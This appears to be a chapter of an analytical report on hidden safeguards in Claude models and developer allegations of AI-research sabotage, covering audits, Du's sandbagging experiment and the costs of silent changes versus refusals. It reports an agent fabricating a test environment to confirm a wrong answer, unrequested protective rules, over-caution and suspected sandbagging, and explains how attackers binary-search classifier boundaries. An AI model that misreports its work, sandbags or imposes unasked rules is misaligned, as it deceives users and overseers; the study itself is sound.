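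More access makes testing easier. Some services return log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. With these, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the endpoints it reached on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) relies on a local copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) explains that, for each prompt, the tester takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from the copy, then checks where the API's answer ranks among them. If both come from the same model, every rank is equally likely. Outsiders can't run this test on Claude or GPT because they have no local copy of either.

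Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware the strongest option. A protected area of the chip can prove which code and weights it ran. Using this hardware reduced total output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, but the provider has to agree to install it.

### When rerouting depends on the question

These audits mostly send harmless prompts, such as Wikipedia passages or requests for random digits, which a safety classifier would be unlikely to flag. If a service sent only questions about software exploits to a weaker model, all 80 requests for random numbers would still reach the advertised model, and the service would pass. Zhang and colleagues calculate their query counts by assuming that every request has the same independent chance of going to the wrong model, which is reasonable for a reseller cutting costs but not for a safeguard.

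The choice of prompts affected the result even in Gao's audit. For one Llama model, the company Fireworks passed when tested with Wikipedia passages but failed with coding tasks and general instructions.

An auditor can use prompts on the sensitive topic, or end such a prompt with a request for random digits. The second method would need new calibration, since the text before the request also affects which digits a model produces. Either way, the auditor needs something to compare the answers with. Samples from last month would reveal a safeguard that the provider added this week, but Anthropic's hidden limits were in Fable 5 from its first day. Vetted partners with access to Mythos 5, which has the same weights and fewer safeguards, could have run the same prompts on both models. Other customers had no unaltered answers to compare theirs with.

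## Telling a safeguard from an ordinary mistake

In late November 2026, several developers began to believe that Claude was sabotaging their AI research. They could point to slow training runs and strange settings, but few had anything to compare these with. A test that gets 350 from the dose function instead of 750 proves that something is wrong, but attributing the error to a safeguard requires other evidence.

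### The allegations and the denial

On 24 November, Pietro Schirano, head of the company MagicPath, wrote on X that Claude models "will try to sabotage the work at every stage" of AI research. Schirano, whose online profiles list past work for Anthropic, also released a "DoNotSabotage" skill, a set of instructions that makes an agent send research work to other models. Two days later, a developer posting as Astropulse reported the same problem. Du's *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) quotes both posts and gives a count of 1.2 million views for the second.

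Astropulse was sceptical at first, according to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), a German news article. As evidence, the post compared two models in training, one that Claude had managed for 24,000 steps and one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. Astropulse then had Gemini audit other projects, and reported that it had found "active decisions" to slow down their tools.

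Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work, and blamed part of the alarm on screenshots of an outdated system card, which described the hidden limits that Anthropic had removed from Fable 5 in June. Arbus wrote that training had weakened Fable 5.2's research skills, but that Anthropic had announced this, and that it was a limit on capability rather than silent sabotage. Arbus added that over-caution, the suspected cause of many other complaints, also occurred in Opus 5.5, which did not have those training changes.

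The two sides disagree partly about what counts as sabotage. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, replied to Arbus that quietly making a model worse at work that competes with its maker's business is sabotage, whatever the maker calls it. But his definition doesn't help establish whether anyone did this to Schirano or Astropulse.

### Six explanations for one bad setting

Suppose an agent writes this line in a training script:

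```python
learning_rate = 0.0003
```

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves a model's weights. If 0.003 would have worked much better in this invented project than the rate the agent wrote, the model will learn very slowly, and the line of code will look the same whether a safeguard or an ordinary mistake led the agent to write it.

The task may simply have been hard. Nobody has published a recipe for a new kind of model, so the agent had to guess. KIberblick reports that some developers on Hacker News found Claude and OpenAI's Codex equally clumsy once a project went beyond what is well documented. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which introduces a demanding coding benchmark, describes models as struggling to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints. Opus 5.5 led the benchmark at launch, scoring only 45.5%. Research judgment is weak in other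 fields too. When experts used Mythos 5.2 on biology problems, Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of minor variations on existing work, according to a passage from the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Chance is another possibility, because language models choose their words partly at random. If an agent succeeds at some task 60% of the time, two identical runs will have different outcomes 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a Shandong University experiment in which rerunning an unchanged agent typically changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks. Someone who tries Claude once and Gemini once can easily mistake this random variation for a difference between the companies.

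The agent may instead have been trying to help. It might have lowered the learning rate without saying so because the loss had jumped around earlier. Breunig attributes many of the complaints to users mistaking an agent's initiative for sabotage. The user's wording can add to the problem. *coding agents arent broken the instructions are* (2026), a commentary on an experiment with coding agents, points out that "Fix this bug" primes an agent to change something even when it should leave the code alone. It recommends asking the agent to evaluate whether any change is needed.

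An over-cautious agent may make the same edit for a protective reason. It may have decided early in a long session that fast training was risky, written this down as a rule, and kept following it, as the sub-agents at Keeper apparently did with skin tone. Telling the agent to freeze every setting might stop the edit in either case, so the result can't show whether the agent was trying to help or being over-cautious. The agent's notes from before the complaint are more useful because they may include the rule and the harm it was meant to prevent.

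Under the remaining two explanations, Anthropic caused the poor choice of value. Training may have left the model without the skill to choose a better one, or a safeguard may have altered the request or the model's activations while the request was being processed. A limit from training is in the weights, so it is present wherever those weights are used, whereas an intervention during serving can depend on the account, the date or a word in the prompt.

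| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Other companies' models fail at the same point | Claude does well on equally hard tasks outside AI |
| Random variation | Fresh runs of the same request give scattered results | Nearly every run has the same flaw |
| Unrequested helpfulness | The edits stop when the user freezes the settings | The agent's notes give a protective reason |
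| Over-caution | The notes contain a rule that nobody asked for | The flaw appears at the first step of every new session |
| Limit from training | Certain skills are weak in every session since release | An older model without the limit is just as weak |
| Intervention while serving | The same weights do better without the safeguards | The weakness remains when the safeguards are off |

Several of these can be true at once. A hard task requires an agent to make more decisions, which gives it more chances to help in the wrong way.

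A log with no sign of a refusal or fallback rules out Anthropic's documented, visible safeguards, but not a hidden one. *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) describes a code-checking tool with three possible verdicts: confirmed, refuted and not established. If the tool searches for code that calls a function and finds none, it returns "not established", because its search can miss some callers. The public evidence on the November cases likewise neither confirms nor refutes hidden intervention.

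### Why an apology proves little

When Schirano confronted Claude, it admitted a mistake but gave no explanation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese news report on the dispute.

Bayes' rule puts numbers on Breunig's point that models nearly always apologise:

odds after = odds before × P(apology | sabotage) ÷ P(apology | no sabotage)

Suppose a developer puts the chance of sabotage at 10%, and Claude apologises in 98% of cases with sabotage and 95% of cases without it. An apology then multiplies the odds of sabotage by 98 ÷ 95, or about 1.03, which raises the chance to 10.3%. An apology that Claude gave only after sabotage would prove sabotage, but nobody has shown that such apologies exist.

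Even a detailed confession from Claude is weak evidence that a safeguard caused the error. If a hidden safeguard had shifted the model's activations, the conversation might contain no trace of it, and Claude would have to construct an explanation from the text it can see. It could just as easily construct an innocent explanation and deny that a safeguard was involved, so neither Anthropic nor its critics can rely on Claude's account.

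Models can even fabricate supporting evidence. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking Codex, with an older model, to find the edit that had introduced a bug. After some obviously wrong answers, Codex named a plausible edit and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the edit and failing after it. When he repeated the steps by hand, he got a different result. Codex had built an artificial browser environment that produced the failure. The next edit it named was the right one.

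### Why another model's audit proves little

An auditor that reads only the finished code can see the line `learning_rate = 0.0003` but not why it is there. Gemini may well be right that the value is bad, but calling it an "active decision" doesn't help distinguish a safeguard from a mistake, because every line of a program results from some decision.

A blind audit would be more informative. The investigator could collect scripts for the same tasks from Claude, other models and human programmers, remove the names, and ask the auditor to mark any deliberate weakening. If the auditor marks 30 of 100 scripts by Claude and 29 of 100 by everyone else, it is mostly detecting ordinary bad code. If it marks 30 and 5, the difference would be worth pursuing, but Claude might be sabotaging the task or might just be worse at it. To tell which, the investigator could add scripts that Claude wrote for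 equally difficult work outside AI.

### The limits in Fable 5.2

Anthropic confirmed one of the six explanations for Fable 5.2 when it announced the training limits on that model at launch. The limits cover skills such as optimising kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on AI chips. According to KIberblick, the announcement explicitly exempts classical AI and machine-learning research, coding by agents, and interpretability research, which studies how models work inside. Requests on a small set of topics, including kernels for certain non-standard chips, visibly fall back to Opus 5. When Anthropic's API refuses such a request because it could help build a competing model, the refusal carries the category `frontier_llm`. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can also trigger this refusal.

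The boundary between ordinary and restricted work is blurry. Astropulse was training a model, which the developer could consider ordinary machine learning even if it required a skill that Anthropic had restricted. A developer who gets a weak answer near that boundary can't tell from the answer whether the restriction caused the weakness.

A comparison of two models could help. Anthropic puts Fable 5.2 at about the level of Opus 5.5 in the restricted areas, and sells it as the stronger model overall. Let F and O be the success rates of Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, on restricted tasks (r) and on neighbouring tasks that Anthropic left alone (n). Then the size of the limit is roughly

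(Fₙ − Oₙ) − (Fᵣ − Oᵣ)

If Fable 5.2 is 15 points ahead on the neighbouring tasks and level on the restricted ones, the estimated effect of the limit is 15 points. This assumes that Fable 5.2 would have had the same lead on both sets of tasks without the limit, which is a strong assumption because models rarely improve evenly.

The evaluation group METR found little sign that Mythos 5.2 is generally weak at AI research. METR (2026) judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on its strong performance on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun task and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, so the result is also relevant to Fable users. However, METR tested an early version in September, and Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary.

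Kowalski (2026) reports in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* that, according to the system card, Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. That could explain many complaints, because a developer who asks for an experiment and gets a write-up without one has reason to be angry. But the percentage doesn't show why the model quit. An agent might quit because it expects the experiment to fail, because it has learned that a confident report earns a good grade, or because of a safeguard. It would help to compare this rate with Opus 5.5's on the same tests, and with Mythos 5.2's on equally long tasks in another subject. METR's result suggests that Mythos 5.2 doesn't quit early in every kind of AI research.

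### Du's experiment

Xinya Du tested whether Claude works differently when it learns that its code will help build another AI model. The agent was Claude Code running Opus 5.5, and the tasks stayed the same while the introduction changed. The first version of the study had three introductions, or framings, and 295 sessions. The current version, which Zafar describes, has four framings and 855 sessions:

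- Plain: only the task.
- Training data: the code will become training data for a new model.
- Unreviewed: the same, and no human will review the code.
- Staff review: the code will become training data, and a staff engineer reviews every line and signs off by name.

Most sessions used KernelBench, in which the agent speeds up part of a neural network by writing kernels for a graphics chip. A session passed if its kernel compiled, gave the right results on fresh random inputs, and ran faster than PyTorch, the standard software. In Du's other task, the agent had to find and fix one bug planted in nanoGPT, a small program for training language models. Du ran the repaired script for 2,500 steps and measured the validation loss, which is lower when the model predicts unseen text better. The repair passed if the best loss fell between 1.361 and 1.511, the range for the script without the bug.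 The agent's reports about its own work did not count towards the score.

The first KernelBench run seemed to support the allegations. On eight network architectures, the pass rate was 92% with the plain framing and 69% with the unreviewed one, a fall of 23 percentage points, or 25% in relative terms. But each session had a limit of 20 minutes, and KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026) reports that 39% of the unreviewed sessions ran into it, compared with 5% of the plain ones. That difference of 34 points is larger than the fall in the pass rate, so lack of time could account for the whole fall. (It needn't have, because some of the interrupted sessions had already saved a kernel that passed.)

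Du repeated the experiment on 36 other architectures. The gap shrank to 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% worse to 11% better, so the data were consistent with either a serious loss of quality or no loss at all. The training-data framing also did worse than the unreviewed one, which would be surprising if more suspicious circumstances led to more sabotage. With a limit of 60 minutes, about nine in ten kernels passed under every framing.

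The extra effort was more persistent. Even in the 60-minute run, unreviewed sessions lasted 25% longer and took 22% more turns than plain ones. Staff-review sessions were slightly shorter than plain ones, though that difference could be due to chance. The unreviewed and staff-review framings both mention training data, so the extra work seems to come from the lack of review rather than the subject of AI development. Du suggests this may be because the agent checks its own work more. On nanoGPT, Claude fixed the bug in all 162 sessions.

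Du argued that the pattern doesn't fit sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, because the agent did more work. This argument is weak on its own, since an agent can waste time on purpose. The equal pass rates in the longer sessions are better evidence against sandbagging.

These tests would still miss some kinds of weakening. A kernel that is 1% faster than PyTorch passes, and so does one that is three times as fast, so Claude could have held back most of the possible speed without affecting the score. The nanoGPT bug was easy enough that every session fixed it, so the test could not show a difference in success rates. Comments in the first KernelBench grading script also revealed the purpose of the study, and models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding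 that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 36% of behavioural audits of Opus 5.5 and 43% of those of Mythos 5.2. Those audits look for misconduct, so the figures may be much lower for a plain coding task.

The design can also detect only causes that depend on the framing. Du compared Opus 5.5 with itself, so a constant weakness from training, or a hidden safeguard that responded to kernels in general, would have lowered the results under every framing equally and not shown up in the comparison. The results count against the claim that Opus 5.5 does worse work when told that the code is for a new model, but they are little evidence about Fable 5.2, the model whose research skills Anthropic says it limited. One Hacker News user asked for a further control, a task unrelated to AI with and without human review, to show whether the extra effort has anything to do with AI.

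### How many runs it takes

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of plain tasks and 45% of the same tasks when the user mentions AI research. A drop of 15 points would matter to anyone paying for the work, but it is surprisingly hard to detect. By convention, an experiment should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and at least an 80% chance of finding one that exists (the power). For success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of runs needed in each condition is

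n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Here p̄ is 0.525, so

n = (1.384 + 0.588)² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 173

Testing for the drop takes 346 runs with two conditions and 692 with four, which is about as many as all of Du's KernelBench sessions combined. With 20 runs per condition, already more than most users would do, the chance of detecting the drop is only about 15%.

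Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. A fall from 92% to 86%, close to the 7% relative gap in Du's rerun, would take about 426 runs per condition. The formula also treats every run as independent. If an investigator runs eight tasks twenty times each, and the framing affects only one or two of them, the result depends heavily on which eight tasks they picked. Adding tasks is usually better than repeating the same ones.

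When many people run small comparisons, some will get misleading results by chance. If 1,000 developers each ran a fair two-sided test at the 5% level on a model with nothing wrong with it, about 25 would find it significantly worse. Those 25 would also be the most likely to post their charts.

### The records to keep

An investigator who arrives after the event can only work with what the developer saved. For the invented training script, that would ideally include:

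- the exact request, the standing instructions, and the full session, with every note that passed between sub-agents
- the code before and after each edit, with the data, random seeds, hardware and time limit for each run
- for every reply, the model requested, the model that answered, and the reason the reply ended
- the date, the version of the agent software, and the session ID, which Claude Code displays with the command `/status`
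- every run, including those in which nothing went wrong

People tend to leave out the successful runs, so ten screenshots of bad sessions could come from twelve sessions or two thousand.

With these records, an investigator can rerun the request in fresh sessions, change one thing at a time, and check whether a rule in the notes came before the bad setting. These tests may be enough to identify chance, over-caution or an unrequested edit as the cause. To rule out a hidden intervention during serving, the investigator also needs Anthropic's records of which classifiers ran on the session, whether anything changed the prompt or the activations, and which weights produced each reply. Arbus asked people with complaints to send their session IDs, which should let Anthropic look up at least some of this. The developer would then have to trust Anthropic's answer, unless someone independent could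 read the same records.

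## Whether a silent change is worse than a visible refusal

Developers who get a bad answer can't rule out a hidden safeguard as the cause. That is a reason to object to hidden safeguards, but not a decisive one, because a safeguard that people can't detect may be harder to defeat. It could also do less damage overall than a visible one if it affects far fewer people by mistake.

Whether a silent change is worse than a visible refusal depends on who receives it. That may be a misuser, who wants help with something the safeguard exists to prevent, or someone wrongly flagged for a harmless request, such as the hospital developer whose records contain the word "overdose". Most arguments against silent changes are about wrongly flagged users, and most arguments for them are about misusers, so both sides can be right.

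### What silence costs a harmless user

A developer who gets a refusal knows to reword the request, write the function by hand or try another company's model. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, a critical blog post about Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, contrasts this with a weakened answer, where the user can't tell whether the cause is a hidden limit, a hard problem or a badly written prompt.

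This argument assumes that the researcher can switch to another model. Nathan Lambert called Fable 5 the smartest model available to the public at its release (*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Interconnects), so a researcher might have found no equal substitute. But a notice matters even more in that case, because no other model is good enough to check the answer.

Silence also prevents people from reporting false positives. When Anthropic made the limits visible in June 2026, its developer account on X, ClaudeDevs, told users they could report a mistaken flag with the `/feedback` command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down in the apps, or an appeal form for the API (*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*). None of these helps someone who doesn't know that a safeguard has acted. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* says that users' complaints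 made Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise, and that a hidden safeguard could gradually grow in scope without outsiders noticing.

Anthropic could review a sample of hidden flags itself, which would catch the obvious mistakes. Borderline requests would still be hard to judge, because code for preparing training data can look much the same whether it is for a frontier model or a small company's product.

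Fable 5's biology safeguard shows that a visible safeguard can become much narrower. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, and told users whenever a weaker model answered instead. Two months later, a retrained classifier cut these fallbacks by about 85% in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and consulted experts inside and outside the company. It isn't clear how much users' complaints contributed, so this is only moderate evidence for the value of reporting.

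A silent change can also spread errors into later work, as happened with the false total of 350. In research, a weakened data pipeline could make a good idea look bad, and the researcher might never return to it. The damage depends heavily on the type of weakening, though. Code that is correct but slow wastes computing time but doesn't put wrong numbers into later work.

Silent changes also make people distrust answers that the safeguard never touched. Lambert wrote that he could not trust the model in his own field, building models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes asking friends in AI safety research whether their work would trigger the hidden limits. Almost none could tell, so they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that other critics worried academics could no longer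 benchmark the model.

How reasonable this distrust is depends on the customer. Suppose 10% of the model's ordinary answers to difficult requests are bad, and every weakened answer is bad. Then the chance that a given bad answer came from the safeguard is:

- for a customer with 0.03% of answers weakened: 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 10) ≈ 0.3%
- for a laboratory with 30% weakened: 30 ÷ (30 + 7) ≈ 81%

If a hospital blamed the safeguard, it would nearly always be wrong, but the laboratory would usually be right to do so. An academic group that trains small models cannot tell whether its situation is more like the hospital's or the laboratory's.

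Sensible people check a model's work anyway, but they decide how much to check by how often they expect errors, and a hidden safeguard makes that hard to estimate. It can also create distrust that outlasts the safeguard. Lambert praised Anthropic for making the limits visible but added that this did not fully repair the broken trust, and in November screenshots of the outdated system card were still prompting accusations of sabotage.

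*Fable 5 Considered Harmful* also objects that customers paid full price for weakened answers. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a request with 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens cost $3 whether or not the answer was weakened. The complaint is fair, but $3 is very little compared with the value of the engineer's lost time.

### Why a company might hide a safeguard

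*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained its original choice. The company argued that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, and that making them robust takes time. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and so release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

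In a simplified case of probing, an attacker has one wording that the classifier blocks and another that it allows, with 1,000 gradual steps between them. If every reply reveals whether the classifier triggered, the attacker can try the middle step, discard half the range, and repeat. Ten requests are enough to find the boundary, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The UK's AI Security Institute has published a more sophisticated technique, boundary-point jailbreaking, which uses this type of feedback to get past Anthropic's classifiers.

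If the only sign of the safeguard is somewhat worse code, the attacker needs many runs to detect it at each of the ten steps. Telling a success rate of 60% from one of 45% takes about 173 runs per condition, by the formula used earlier for Claude's research work. With one set of runs as a baseline and one for each step, the attacker needs about 1,900 runs instead of ten.

Probing is also a reason to make visible safeguards broader. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only harmless material. If attackers can't find the boundary, the margin can be thinner, so fewer harmless requests are blocked. This is presumably what Anthropic meant by aiming hidden safeguards more narrowly.

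A broader safeguard can flag more harmless requests. In June, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. ClaudeDevs gave a similar warning about the frontier AI safeguard, saying that making it visible would make it easier to get around, so keeping it robust would "unfortunately mean more false positives" until the classifiers improved.

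It's less clear how long silence would delay a capable attacker. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* predicted that China would need only a few hours to learn the pattern and would then treat weakened answers as refusals. Another replied that someone who has never seen an unweakened answer may struggle to recognise a weakened one. That seems right for a single answer, but a large laboratory can test the model on tasks for which it already has good solutions, and it needs to do this only once for each kind of request. A small team has neither the solutions nor the budget to do the same, so silent changes may mislead harmless users more reliably than the well-funded rivals they were aimed at.

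The same post points out that if hidden safeguards are so robust, it is odd that Anthropic didn't also use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic's statement suggests that it hid the frontier AI safeguard mainly because building a robust visible one would have taken longer. It was willing to block nearly everything in biology. A hidden biology safeguard would also have given some doctors worse answers without their knowledge.

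Another argument for silence is that partial help may be better than none. The original system card promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully", and a developer with a mediocre data pipeline may well be better off than one with nothing. But a visible fallback provides partial help too. One commenter got an answer from Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and wrote that the work was good enough that only the notice revealed the switch. The value of partial help is therefore a reason to prefer a fallback to a block, but it isn't a reason to hide the fallback. (Visible fallbacks have their own irritations. A user who replied to ClaudeDevs complained of having to stop Opus, switch back to Fable and try again.)

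The alternative to a hidden safeguard might also have been not releasing the model. Anthropic estimated that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, and some wrongly flagged users would surely have preferred a secretly limited model to none. But Anthropic announced a visible replacement for the hidden safeguard on frontier AI requests within two days of the release. The actual alternative in that case was a less precise visible safeguard, so it matters a great deal how many more false positives the visible one produces.

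### Counting the hours

Consider only wrongly flagged users for now. Suppose a refusal costs a developer half an hour to read the notice and get the function some other way. If the safeguard silently changes the function instead, suppose the developer finds out half the time, after 10 hours of testing and repairs, and still needs the half-hour to replace it. In the other half of cases nobody finds out, and the changed function wastes 40 hours of later work. These numbers are invented, but they allow a comparison:

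average cost of a silent change = 0.5 × 10.5 + 0.5 × 40 = 25.25 hours

That is 50.5 times the harm of a refusal, so the hidden safeguard does the same total harm as the visible one only if it flags about one-fiftieth as many harmless requests.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Cost of a refusal | Average cost of a silent change | False positives at which silence breaks even |
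|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.5 hours | 25.25 hours | About 1/50 as many |
| The developer finds 90% of the changes | 0.5 hours | 13.45 hours | About 1/27 as many |
| No other model can do the job, so a refusal costs a day's work | 8 hours | 29 hours | About 1/4 as many |
| The weakening is mild, and costs 1.5 hours if found and 1 hour if not | 0.5 hours | 1.25 hours | 2/5 as many |
| The code is only a little slow, and costs 1.5 hours in the 10% of cases found and 0.2 hours in the rest | 0.5 hours | 0.33 hours | About 1.5 times as many |

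Under the last set of assumptions, a silent change does less harm than a visible refusal, even if both safeguards make the same number of mistakes. A developer might reasonably accept such a limit, but would need to know in advance that it would only ever make code a little slower, and Anthropic didn't promise that when it used the phrase "limit effectiveness."

Rare disasters have the opposite effect. If one undiscovered change in a thousand caused damage worth 50,000 hours of work, the average in the first row would rise by 25 hours, roughly doubling. For software that adds up doses, the risk of such a disaster could easily outweigh everything else in the table.

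The comparison also gives a rough idea of how many more mistakes Anthropic's visible safeguard could make before it became the worse option. Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. As *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* points out, this figure measures how often the safeguard triggers, not how often it is wrong. If all of those triggers were mistakes, the visible replacement could wrongly flag about 1.5% of traffic before it became worse for harmless users. If only one in ten were, the threshold would be about 0.15%.

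Anthropic hasn't published the equivalent figure for the replacement. According to its launch post, which Interconnects quotes, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback, so the safeguards that were visible from the start affected fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure can't be compared directly with the 1.5% because one session can contain many requests, but it suggests that broad visible safeguards could come close to the threshold or exceed it.

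### Adding the benefit of stopping misuse

The comparison so far ignores the purpose of a safeguard, which is to hinder misuse. The hours a misuser wastes on a weakened answer should not count as a harm, and may even be a benefit. After a refusal, misusers and harmless users alike know to try something else.

Anthropic was concerned about serious misuse. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), for *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that the United States and its allies were ahead in advanced chips and the software that runs them. It said the safeguards keep Claude from eroding this lead, for example by optimising adversaries' chips.

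Suppose a visible safeguard wrongly flags 5,000 harmless requests a month, while a hidden one flags only 500. With the original costs per request, harmless users lose:

- visible: 5,000 × 0.5 = 2,500 hours
- hidden: 500 × 25.25 = 12,625 hours

The hidden safeguard takes up 10,125 more hours of their time than the visible one. If it also stops 100 misuses that the visible one would have missed, it does less harm overall whenever the average misuse does damage equivalent to more than about 101 lost hours. A successful cyberattack on a hospital could do far more damage than that.

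But a company can also make its visible safeguard broader. With the same 12,625 hours lost, it could refuse 25,250 harmless requests, about five times as many as before. If the broader safeguard also stopped the 100 extra misuses, hiding it would have no advantage. A silent change is better only if a visible safeguard can't give the same protection for the same number of hours lost, and nobody outside Anthropic has the data to test this for Fable 5.

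Adding up hours also doesn't account for who is harmed and who benefits. The silent change harms the wrongly flagged developer, while the benefit goes to people who might have suffered from the misuse. Societies sometimes accept such arrangements, as with airport searches, but a traveller delayed by a search knows about it and can complain.

### How people react to refusals

Studies of chatbot users partly support the view that partial help is better than none. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Partial compliance, which gave general information without the details needed to act on it, reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The person's motive for asking made little difference.

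*"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"* (Wester et al., 2024) compared several ways to deny a request. People found a brief denial with no explanation more frustrating and less useful than the other styles, and they generally liked denials that directed them to something the model could do.

These results support partial help only when people can see which of the steps they asked for are missing, so they don't support silent changes. The participants also rated responses they had just read, so a silently weakened program might get excellent ratings that don't reflect the harm of relying on its faulty results for a month.

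### What the developers have promised

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its model Claude, Anthropic asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic calls it "deceptively sandbagging" if Claude passes off a deliberately worse answer as its best. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons for declining, but it should be open about not helping.

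This rule covers Claude's own choices, so it doesn't apply to a steering vector that Anthropic adds from outside. Claude would have broken the rule if it had chosen to do what the hidden limits did, and the result for the user is much the same either way. Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user "categorically misaligned", even though in this case the model would have been doing what its maker intended.

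Anthropic has made more specific promises about the safeguards around its models. It promised to notify users when its new cybersecurity classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, and ClaudeDevs promised a visible fallback for frontier AI requests "every time it happens". Both promises concern particular safeguards on one model, so they would not automatically cover the next model.

OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution is its Model Spec, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls "our public description of how we want our models to behave". An older version, *Model Spec* (2025), has an example that resembles the dispute at Keeper, the matchmaking company whose code Claude allegedly changed. A user asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people. In the recommended response, the model first tells the user that it has left out the exclusion and why,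 then writes the advertisement without it. In a matching example, the user wants to exclude parents, and the model includes the condition. If Claude had followed the first example at Keeper, the engineers would have known in October that the skin-tone preferences were gone.

OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The new version also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). The Spec tells the model to raise overlooked consequences with the user and leave the decision to them.

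One change goes slightly the other way. The principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions used to be a root-level rule, which neither developers nor users can override, but it is now a user-level rule, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regretted this but reported Claude Opus's assessment that it changes little in practice, given what users could already do. It could matter when the user isn't the person who relies on the result. A developer in a hurry could tell an agent not to report side effects, and the nurse who later used the program would have had no say.

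KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Even a model that followed the Spec perfectly could not have prevented the unannounced switch from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, because OpenAI's servers made the switch before either model answered. A rule against silent changes therefore has to apply to the company that runs the servers as well as to the model.

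### What a notice should contain

For a person to act on a notice, it has to identify the affected result and explain what the safeguard did to it. It should also make clear whether the result is still safe to use and what to do next. For the nurse's screen, this would be enough:

> Total unavailable. A content filter removed one of this patient's three records. Check the paper chart. Report a mistake with reference 4471.

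The notice leaves out the incomplete total of 350 because a busy nurse might use the number without reading the rest. It also leaves out the word that triggered the filter, which the hospital's engineers can look up with the reference number. An outsider learns only that something was removed. This still gives an attacker some feedback, but a company can limit it by restricting accounts that repeatedly trigger a safeguard.

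Other programs need the same information in separate fields:

```json
{
  "total_mg": null,
  "complete": false,
  "safeguard_action": "record_removed",
  "records_received": 2,
  "records_expected": 3,
  "reference": "4471"
}
```

The empty total should stop a program that ignores the other fields.

If a model openly declines part of a coding task, the restriction can carry its own notice, so that it reaches the nurse as well as the developer:

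```python
def total_dose(records):
    for record in records:
        if "overdose" in record["label"]:
            raise ValueError(
                "No total: this function does not handle overdose records"
            )
    return sum(record["mg"] for record in records)
```

This function is less useful than the original, and the caution behind it is still misplaced. But anyone who gives it the patient's three records gets an error with an explanation, even if the developer who read the model's message left years ago.

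When agents work in groups, each should pass the notice on, and the final report to the humans should include it. At Keeper, the note about skin tone was in the logs, but the shortened update to leadership left it out. Even an update of only a few lines should mention a changed requirement.

Too many notices can be as bad as none, because people learn to click past them. A lawyer would accept a warning under every answer that "safeguards may have affected this response," but the nurse couldn't tell from it which answers had been changed. A notice should therefore appear only when a safeguard has changed the result it accompanies.

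### When an edit can go unannounced

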